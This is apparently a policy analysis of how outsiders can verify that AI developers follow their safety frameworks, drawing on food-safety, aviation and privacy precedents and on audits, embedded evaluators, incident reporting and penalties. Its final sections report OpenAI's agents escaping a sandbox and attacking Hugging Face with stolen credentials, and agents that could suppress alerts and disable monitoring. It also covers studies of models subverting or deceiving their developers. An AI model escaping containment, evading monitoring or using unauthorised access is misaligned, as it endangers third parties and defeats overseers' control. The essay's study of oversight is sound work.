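US food regulators require companies to write safety plans and follow them, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant lists what could contaminate its food at each stage of production and identifies the points where it can control the danger. It sets a limit for each point, checks that it stays within the limits, keeps records and decides in advance what to do if it breaches one. For example, a plant might set a maximum temperature for its cold store, record the temperature every hour and hold back any meat that gets too warm. An AI safety framework has a similar structure, with capability thresholds in place of temperature limits.

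The US Department of Agriculture introduced these rules for meat and poultry in the late 1990s. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella contamination then fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illness from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001.

These figures have no comparison group, and the department had also begun testing meat against limits for Salmonella. Plants might have become cleaner because they planned better, because they expected to fail the tests, or for some unrelated reason.

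The plans were often poor. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. Of those 44, 42 had not completed their hazard analyses. The 47 were less than 1 percent of the plants the department inspected and may not have been typical. Still, incomplete analyses are to be expected if plants must pay to control the hazards they find.

The department had inspectors at every meat plant, and they were used to examining carcasses by sight and smell. They could tell whether a plant was following its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan covered the right microbes. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review every plan. Anyone who checks only whether an AI developer follows its framework could likewise miss a danger that the framework doesn't mention.

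The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees fish processors, had fewer resources. Its inspectors visited once a year and looked at a single product line. On about half the visits the line wasn't running, so the inspectors could only read the records. After three years, most processors' plans still didn't comply with the rules. Coglianese and Lazer also cite a critic who warned that companies had little reason to keep honest records if employees who reported falsification weren't protected.

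A regulator can check plans before companies use them, as Canada did for fish processors. This catches hazards missing from a plan sooner, but it takes more staff and could delay improvements. Reviewing the plans of thousands of food plants may be too expensive. Reviews are more practical for AI because there are few large developers, although reviewers would need scarce expertise and developers revise their frameworks often.

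### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

In aviation, the US government went further and delegated part of the regulator's own work to a company's employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety requirements, and it allows some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, to check designs on its behalf. These employees use the government's power, so principal-agent theory applies to them more directly than to an AI developer testing its own model.

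Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight. It described four instances in which authorized representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests.

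In one case, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that emphasising it would increase costs, certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing didn't properly address these concerns, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA. In another case, Boeing knew that a warning light did not work on many of the aircraft it was delivering.

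The committee acknowledged that some of these omissions, such as Boeing not sharing the simulator result, broke no FAA rule. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the procedure had a serious gap, because a manufacturer could follow it without telling the regulator about a test that undermined an important safety assumption.

The representatives were also under pressure. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to keep the 737 MAX on schedule. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't establish that pressure caused any particular omission, but people who fear for their careers will find it hard to act for a regulator against their employer.

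The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for a different aircraft, so returning certification work to government employees would not have fully solved the problem. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 34 percent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues didn't report safety problems.

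FAA engineers could hardly have acted on a test that nobody showed them, but it is impossible to know whether they would have understood the danger of MCAS if they had done all the work themselves. An AI developer's safety staff could likewise have a worrying test result as a release date approaches. Making them formally responsible to a regulator would help only if the law also specified which results they had to report and protected them when they did.

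### Enforcing companies' privacy promises

California's requirement that AI developers follow their published frameworks most closely resembles the way the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces privacy policies. Companies write these policies themselves, and for much of the American economy no federal law prescribes what they must promise. Since the late 1990s the FTC has used its general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices to act against companies that break them. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) examines more than 150 of the FTC's complaints.

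Customers who sued companies for breaking their privacy policies usually failed, often because courts decided that the policy was not a contract or that the customer couldn't show a loss. The FTC therefore became the main enforcer, and its cases cover all three kinds of drift.

Eli Lilly, a drug company, departed from its policy when an email to 669 people disclosed personal information connected with its website for the antidepressant Prozac. The FTC objected that the company had promised to protect the information but had not properly trained or supervised the employee who sent the email, or tested the program used to send it. The FTC was enforcing procedures and didn't treat the leak alone as proof of a broken promise. A state might similarly act against an AI developer for skipping a promised test, even if the test would have found nothing.

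The case of the retailer Sears is closer to reinterpretation. Sears told customers in a long licence agreement that its software would track their "online browsing", but the software also recorded secure sessions, including online shopping and visits to customers' accounts. The FTC called the disclosure inadequate and therefore deceptive. A company couldn't rely on a broad phrase that customers would probably understand more narrowly.

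Gateway Learning promised in its privacy policy not to rent customers' personal data to other companies, then revised the policy to allow it and applied the new terms to data it already held. The FTC considered applying the new terms to that data unfair, even though the revised policy openly allowed the rentals. But the case concerned data that customers had handed over under the old promise. By analogy, an AI developer might have to keep a promised safeguard on a model that customers already use, but could still drop the promise for its next model.

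At first the FTC seemed able to enforce only what companies had chosen to promise. Over time it also acted against practices it considered unfair, regardless of the company's policy. For example, it accused Rental Research Services, which sold personal information, of inadequate security, although the company had promised nothing about security. Of the complaints that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 87 clearly relied on deception and 46 on unfairness.

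Some of the FTC's settlements required a company to set up a comprehensive privacy programme and have independent professionals assess it. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements became a body of law in practice, because companies' lawyers study them for guidance. That is good evidence that companies paid attention, but weaker evidence that they handled data better. The FTC brought only about ten privacy complaints a year on average, and its power to impose fines was limited.

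The same approach would fit catastrophic AI risk less well. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive only if it is likely to affect consumers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot for its safeguards against biological weapons. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, and the FTC doesn't usually count speculative harm. California's law avoids the first problem by making compliance with the framework a duty in itself.

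### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

The FTC's record is also relevant to the objection that companies promise less when they can be punished for breaking a promise. Suppose promising outside testing has a net value of 1 to a developer, but the developer thinks it has a one-in-five chance of breaking the promise by mistake. A fine of 4 would cost it 0.8 on average, so it would still make the promise. A fine of 10 would cost it 2 on average, so it would not. Higher penalties make the remaining promises more reliable, but companies may make fewer or vaguer ones.

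Companies appear to avoid commitments in their privacy policies. *Understanding Privacy Policies*, a 2016 working paper, found that the average policy met 39 percent of the guidelines the FTC issued in 2012. Terms that would cost a company money or restrict its behaviour were less likely to appear. In *Are They Worth Reading?*, Hoke, Cranor and colleagues examined the policies of 75 companies that track people online. Many didn't mention important practices, such as how the company used sensitive information. The industry's own guidelines were also so general that companies could easily comply with them.

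This doesn't show that enforcement made the policies weak, because companies would avoid expensive promises anyway, especially if customers didn't reward them. Cooper observes in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel* that shoppers can easily compare the price of two bookcases but not how two shops handle their data. A company's market also seems to affect its policy, since *Understanding Privacy Policies* found that adult websites gave the clearest notice and cloud computing firms reported more extensively on security.

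Some companies seem to have promised too much despite the risk of enforcement. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, found that 27 percent of 249 policies claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline but were generally inconsistent with it. A company worried about the FTC should have removed such a claim or made it true, but perhaps these companies thought the risk of a complaint was too small to matter.

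The objection is therefore plausible but unproven. A proper test would compare similar companies that faced different risks of punishment, or the same companies before and after that risk changed. Frontier AI laws may make the second comparison possible, because developers published frameworks before California could fine them for a breach. Researchers could compare the old and new promises, although they would have to account for other changes over those years, including changes in the models.

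If the effect is real, a legal minimum would limit it. A company gains less by leaving out a promise of reasonable security if the FTC can punish poor security anyway. California's ten required topics set no such minimum for AI safeguards.

### When written procedures changed conduct

No study of these industries tested each feature of a planning law separately, and *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) found relatively few empirical studies of any kind. The cases still suggest several conditions that made written procedures more likely to affect what companies did. Outsiders can check some of these conditions more easily than others for AI developers.

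| Condition | What outsiders can check for AI developers |
|---|---|
| The safeguard also benefits the company | Partly. They can see which promises survive a revision, but seldom what each one costs |
| Someone with expertise can reject a poor plan | Yes. The EU's AI Office can assess a framework, while California gives no official the power to reject one |
| A regulator measures results itself | Partly. It could try to get past a released model's filters, but couldn't count the catastrophes they prevented |
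| Staff can report bad results without fear | Only with the developer's help or a legal power to question staff, for instance through a confidential survey |
| A minimum applies whatever the company promises | Yes, by reading the law |

Safety plans were more likely to become mere paperwork when inspectors saw little besides a company's records, or when nobody with the right expertise had reviewed the plan. In either case, a company could leave out a hazard that would be expensive to control and still have records that looked complete.

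Such gaps are hard to find because an outsider has to notice something that isn't in the plan. Outsiders can compare what different AI developers' frameworks cover, since a danger that one company plans for and another omits needs an explanation. They can also take each incident a developer reports and ask which part of its framework should have prevented it. If no part applies, the framework has probably missed a hazard, even if the developer followed it fully.

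## How outsiders learn whether a developer follows its procedures

A large frontier developer in California breaks the law if it violates its own framework, but the attorney general can sue only over a violation that somebody has noticed, and most of the evidence is inside the company. From 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to look for such evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun letting independent researchers work in their offices. State laws protect some employees who report problems and require developers to report certain accidents.

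### Annual audits in Illinois

California legislators dropped a yearly audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits in an AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's final text requires every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets that definition, whichever is later.

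An audit is a form of police patrol, because the auditor looks for breaches without waiting for a complaint. But in Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, though, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a legislature can trust an informant whose interests differ from its own only if the informant would lose something by lying. The lead auditor must sign the report, which puts their reputation at risk, but the act sets no penalty for a careless audit. A state could reduce the incentive to be lenient by licensing auditors and assigning them to companies, but Illinois requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and access to technical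 expertise in frontier AI safety.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare documents or show others the evidence later.

An auditor can't check everything. If a developer made 400 decisions last year that its framework covers, and four of them broke it, an auditor who examines 20 at random has only about a 19 percent chance of finding any of the four. A staff member who knew about the violations could tell the auditor where to look. But the act's whistleblower section protects reports to state and federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues, not to auditors, although other employment law might protect such a conversation.

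Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets or security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials can ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the act doesn't explain how. The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, may therefore start with the same redacted report the public sees.

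The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, release reports, misleading statements and summaries of internal risk. It doesn't directly cover the duty to report accidents or the rules that protect whistleblowers.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 so that they can fix problems early. A company that learned it was skipping a promised test could start running it, or could delete the promise before an official audit.

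### What an auditor can check when the company wrote the rules

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but Illinois defines neither phrase. Suppose a developer promises 200 tests in its framework and runs 198. The two missing tests might be trivial, or they might be the only ones that measure whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The act doesn't rank the developer's promises, so the auditor has to decide which matter most.

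Vague promises are even harder to audit. If a framework promises an "appropriate" filter, the auditor could accept whatever the company's safety team approved or form an independent view of what was appropriate. A financial auditor applies accounting rules that the company didn't write. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover how to carry out an audit, not how well a filter should work. An auditor would have a more definite test to apply if the developer had adopted an outside technical standard in its framework.

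Even when a threshold is exact, experts can be unsure whether a company has crossed it, as METR was about Anthropic's threshold for AI research. If that threshold had been in a framework that Illinois law covers, rather than in Anthropic's voluntary policy, an auditor would probably have found no material deviation, because Anthropic had made the assessment it promised and given its reasons. Readers of the auditor's report would have learned that Anthropic followed its procedure, but not that outside experts doubted its conclusion.

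Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control. It will assess whether training encouraged subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

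A company might follow every procedure in its framework and still be wrong about one of these claims. Testing the claims can therefore uncover a danger that a compliance audit would miss. Government inspectors missed microbes in this way when meat plants had left them out of their plans. But an evaluator that finds no subversion hasn't proved there is none, and it may not examine dangers outside the agreed claims.

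Evaluators can also judge a company's reasoning, as METR (2026) did with Anthropic's first Risk Report. METR criticised the report's argument, then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. No law required Anthropic to respond, and checking only whether the report was published on time would have revealed no problem.

### Outside researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to carry out their chief executives' September pledges to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and report their conclusions.

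Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment team, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

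METR's first report from inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and benchmark results. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

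METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they mostly have to trust METR's interpretation of it. The redactions are more of a problem because METR thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

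Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. That exercise assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies, whereas the later one concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, and information about that is more useful to competitors. Evaluators with greater access may often learn more but be able to publish a smaller share of it.

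According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the November report still caused alarm about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

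| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of access | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, practices and incidents | Whether models try to subvert control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Free only with staff OpenAI has approved | Not mentioned in the published terms |
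| What the company may have removed | Material in narrow categories set beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | METR may not reveal redacted material when it criticises a redaction | Apollo may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

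The limit on Transluce affects the models that outsiders can learn least about in other ways, such as the experimental ones that attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce found a serious fault in such a model, it could not tell the public. It will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. Outsiders might not learn whether the committee acted on those findings.

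Transluce can also report which requests for further access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its work. Readers can then tell whether an evaluator looked for a problem and found none or was unable to look.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help outsiders find what they have overlooked. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with a person who approaches it and whom OpenAI hasn't approved, which would discourage anyone who wanted to complain about a manager. OpenAI answered that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen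 the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Of the other two organisations, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Its work may make the models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

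Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but he also thinks the programme falls well short of what Sam Altman promised. Altman's pledge thus became somewhat weaker when OpenAI first set out the details, as a vague safety commitment can when a company applies it.

### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

Before METR's arrangement with Anthropic was public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't check the company the way a regulator checks a bank. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points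 out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

Money seems to be less of a problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. But METR can't do this work without the companies' cooperation. An evaluator that expects to need a company's invitation next year may hesitate to publish a harsh report, even if nobody threatens it.

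These evaluators have nevertheless found faults that the companies would probably rather not have. METR reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. A compliance auditor might have missed these weaknesses while confirming that the system existed and that staff used it.

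An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to documents that METR sees only by invitation. METR has expertise, conversations with staff and wide access to internal systems, none of which the Illinois law guarantees. A statute could combine the auditor's legal right with METR's expertise and access by requiring developers to admit qualified evaluators and forbidding developers to dismiss them for unfavourable findings. So far the companies have only made pledges. According to Anthropic, signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

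### Incident reports and confidential summaries

States also require developers to report certain accidents themselves. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

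The definition decides what officials hear about. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

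A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt, even though no one could retrieve the copies. OpenAI would probably have had to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face only if its AI agents' behaviour fitted the fourth description. The definition might also have excluded many of the losses of control that California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The attorney general learned of these through an investigation.

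The deadline also doesn't help with incidents that a developer hasn't noticed or understood. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the 72 hours might not have begun until July, when an audit revealed the traffic's significance. A shorter deadline would not have helped, but a duty to investigate unexplained traffic might have.

Illinois officials must review developers' reports and may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through records requests. From 2029 the state will publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information about incidents. That could reveal a trend across the industry, but it wouldn't let a watchdog compare an incident with the promises of the company responsible.

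All three states also require regular summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In Illinois these are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials can learn from the summaries about models that no customer has tried. But the developer writes them, and the duty covers "any assessment" it makes, so a developer that does little assessment has little to report. The act gives officials no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, and it keeps the summaries confidential. An official who doubted a summary would have to persuade the attorney general to investigate.

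### Who can raise an alarm

Fire-alarm oversight depends on outsiders who have a reason to complain and the means to do it. The groups challenging the EPA's repeal of its greenhouse gas finding, for example, had lawyers, a public file of evidence and the right to sue.

Safeguards against an AI catastrophe protect almost everybody a little, and nobody knows beforehand who the victims would be. McNollgast expected procedures to serve such numerous, unorganised people badly. A developer's paying customers are easier to organise, but some would prefer a filter that blocks fewer requests. A competitor has the expertise to spot a weak test, but it may not want regulators to examine its own tests next. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project have a reason to complain, but they depend on what companies publish. A company has both evidence and a motive to complain if an AI agent breaks into its computers,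 but only after the harm has occurred.

Outsiders who complain have few rights. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their frontier AI laws. Illinois lets members of the public report incidents, but officials can choose whether to review those reports, while they must review reports from developers. The EPA, by contrast, must respond to every significant comment on a proposed rule.

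Outsiders can also learn from employees, who often know about a breach before anyone else. Illinois forbids developers to punish a "covered employee" for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. From 2028, when developers there must follow their frameworks, failing to do so will count as a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and report to directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the complaint.

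The term covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a product engineer who works on sales features learns that the company switched off a promised filter for business customers. Because the engineer doesn't work on safety, the definition probably excludes them. Illinois's general whistleblower law may still protect the engineer, but they would need a lawyer to be sure, and that uncertainty could keep them quiet. At Boeing, some of the people who checked designs for the regulator feared consequences if they reported pressure, even though reporting it was part of their role.

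California's protections are similar, but a covered employee there can sue over retaliation, ask a court to stop it and recover legal fees. Illinois's frontier AI act gives employees no right to sue, so someone who loses a job would have to use another law or rely on the attorney general.

Employees also need to reach someone who can understand what they have seen. An emergency management agency may not know whether a missing test matters, while an evaluator such as Apollo probably would. Yet Illinois's act doesn't protect reports to auditors, and OpenAI limits who may talk freely to Apollo. Legislators could address both problems without new rules on model testing by protecting confidential conversations with auditors and embedded evaluators.

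## Lawsuits and penalties after a developer has acted

If an auditor or employee reports that a developer skipped a promised test, the state can fine the company or ask a court to stop it, and anyone the model has harmed can sue for compensation. Legislators might not need to prescribe many procedures in advance if developers feared these consequences enough.

### When paying for harm isn't enough

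Under liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to prevent any accident that would cost more than preventing it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who understands the risk, whether the company could pay, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

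Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, which is often the case. Each company can choose precautions that suit it, while a poorly informed official might set a rule that is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. AI developers usually know their models better than any official does, but they can't weigh dangers they haven't noticed. Governments may also know more about some risks, such as what a terrorist group would still need to finish a biological weapon.

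Liability works less well when the damage could exceed the developer's assets. In a hypothetical example, a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a $200 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $500 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer with assets of $100 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it saves money by doing without the safeguard.

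Insurance can sometimes correct this, because insurers charge careless companies more, but it may not be available for the worst AI accidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which several nonprofits filed against AI developers in November 2026, cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

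A company can also escape liability if its victims don't know who harmed them, or if each of them loses too little to sue. Someone who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help may leave no trace of which one they used. A break-in to another company's computers is easier to trace, and that company has a reason to investigate.

Shavell argued that liability costs less to administer than safety regulation, since courts act only when something goes wrong, while officials must apply a safety rule to every company. This advantage is smaller in frontier AI, where there are only a few large developers to supervise. Suing them also takes expertise. In 2025 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*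 (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

Shavell concluded that combining liability and rules is usually best. For frontier AI, the possible scale of a catastrophe and the difficulty of tracing it favour rules set in advance. Liability is better suited to smaller harms that leave evidence.

### How large the fines are

California's SB 53 falls between Shavell's two categories. The state can seek a fine even if nobody was harmed, but only after a developer has broken a duty already in force. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement or failing to report an incident.

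Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would gain $20 million by releasing a model before finishing a promised test, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the authorities will find out and fine it. If it considers only fines, its expected cost for one violation in California is at most $500,000. The table compares this with the maximum fines in New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

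| Law | Maximum fine | Violations needed before the expected fine matches the $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 40 |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 14, if every violation after the first counts as a later one |
| European Union | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1 |

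The EU could fine this developer up to $300 million, and the expected fine would be $150 million. A developer just above California's revenue threshold of $500 million would risk a fine of only about €15 million, or half that on average, and would still profit from the early release.

California's penalty section has no rule for counting violations, so one release could conceivably involve forty. Skipping the test would probably be one violation, and publishing a report that implied the test had taken place would probably be another. A court might also count each missing test or each day of non-compliance separately. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, however, so many violations would cost less than the maximum.

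### What else a developer could lose

Besides paying fines, a developer may lose customers, have to withdraw the model under a court order, or owe damages to victims. Suppose the developer in the example expects the following losses if someone discovers the early release.

| Consequence | Average loss once discovered |
|---|---|
| Fine for one violation in California | $1 million |
| Customers who leave | $12 million |
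| A one-in-three chance of a court order that costs $45 million | $15 million |
| A one-in-five chance of paying $70 million in damages | $14 million |
| Total | $42 million |

With a 0.5 chance of discovery, the expected loss is $21 million, so the developer does slightly better by finishing the test. It would make the same choice without the fine, because the other expected losses come to $20.5 million. Doubling the fine would add only $500,000 to the expected loss, whereas raising the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.6 would add $4.2 million. If the chance fell to 0.4, the expected loss would be $16.8 million and the developer would release early.

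These figures are invented, and each loss is uncertain for its own reasons. Customers may not care about a skipped test. Damages require a victim who can prove harm. A court order depends on somebody asking for one in time, though it has an advantage over a fine. A developer can treat a fine as the price of an early release, but it can't pay to keep selling a model that a judge has ordered it to withdraw.

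A court might also make the company give up its profits, as Bonta has asked a judge to do with OpenAI. In the example, the developer would lose its $20 million gain only in the half of cases that come to light. With no other consequences, it would still be $10 million ahead on average.

### How OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face

The first major test of these tools against a frontier developer began with an accident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and broken into Hugging Face. According to Boone, OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers.

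California Attorney General Bonta reports that OpenAI said it learned it had lost control of the AI agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

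OpenAI doesn't deny that the attack happened. The dispute is mainly about what the company knew beforehand, what it told the public and how much it has told investigators since.

| Subject | What OpenAI or Hugging Face has disclosed | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The escape | AI agents left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment |
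| Warning signs | OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack |
| Monitoring | OpenAI reported in October that AI agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI had misled people by assuring them that it kept tests under strict control |
| Other incidents | OpenAI has published accounts of some of them | OpenAI lost control of AI agents more than 80 times and refused to give full details |

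California still has to prove the allegations in the right-hand column. Whether OpenAI "ignored" a warning or "missed" it could affect how a judge sees the case, because disregarding a warning is more blameworthy than failing to recognise it. California points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which gives some support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable.

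California also objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains models and experiments with them. This can be sensible in testing, because testers can't find out how well a model can hack if a filter blocks every request for help with hacking. But a developer that removes the filter needs a stronger sandbox and closer monitoring. California's case is more persuasive on those points, since the sandbox failed and OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack.

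### California's legal grounds and OpenAI's reply

California's complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights or interests the public shares. The state says that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), its announcement of the suit, the California Department of Justice argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This resembles the economic argument for liability, which holds that the company that creates a risk should bear its cost.

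Besides the alleged breaches of internal policy, the state claims that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If so, the company departed from its commitments while telling the public that it had adequate protections. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had obtained safety concessions from OpenAI when it restructured that year, but he is now asking a court to change the company's practices.

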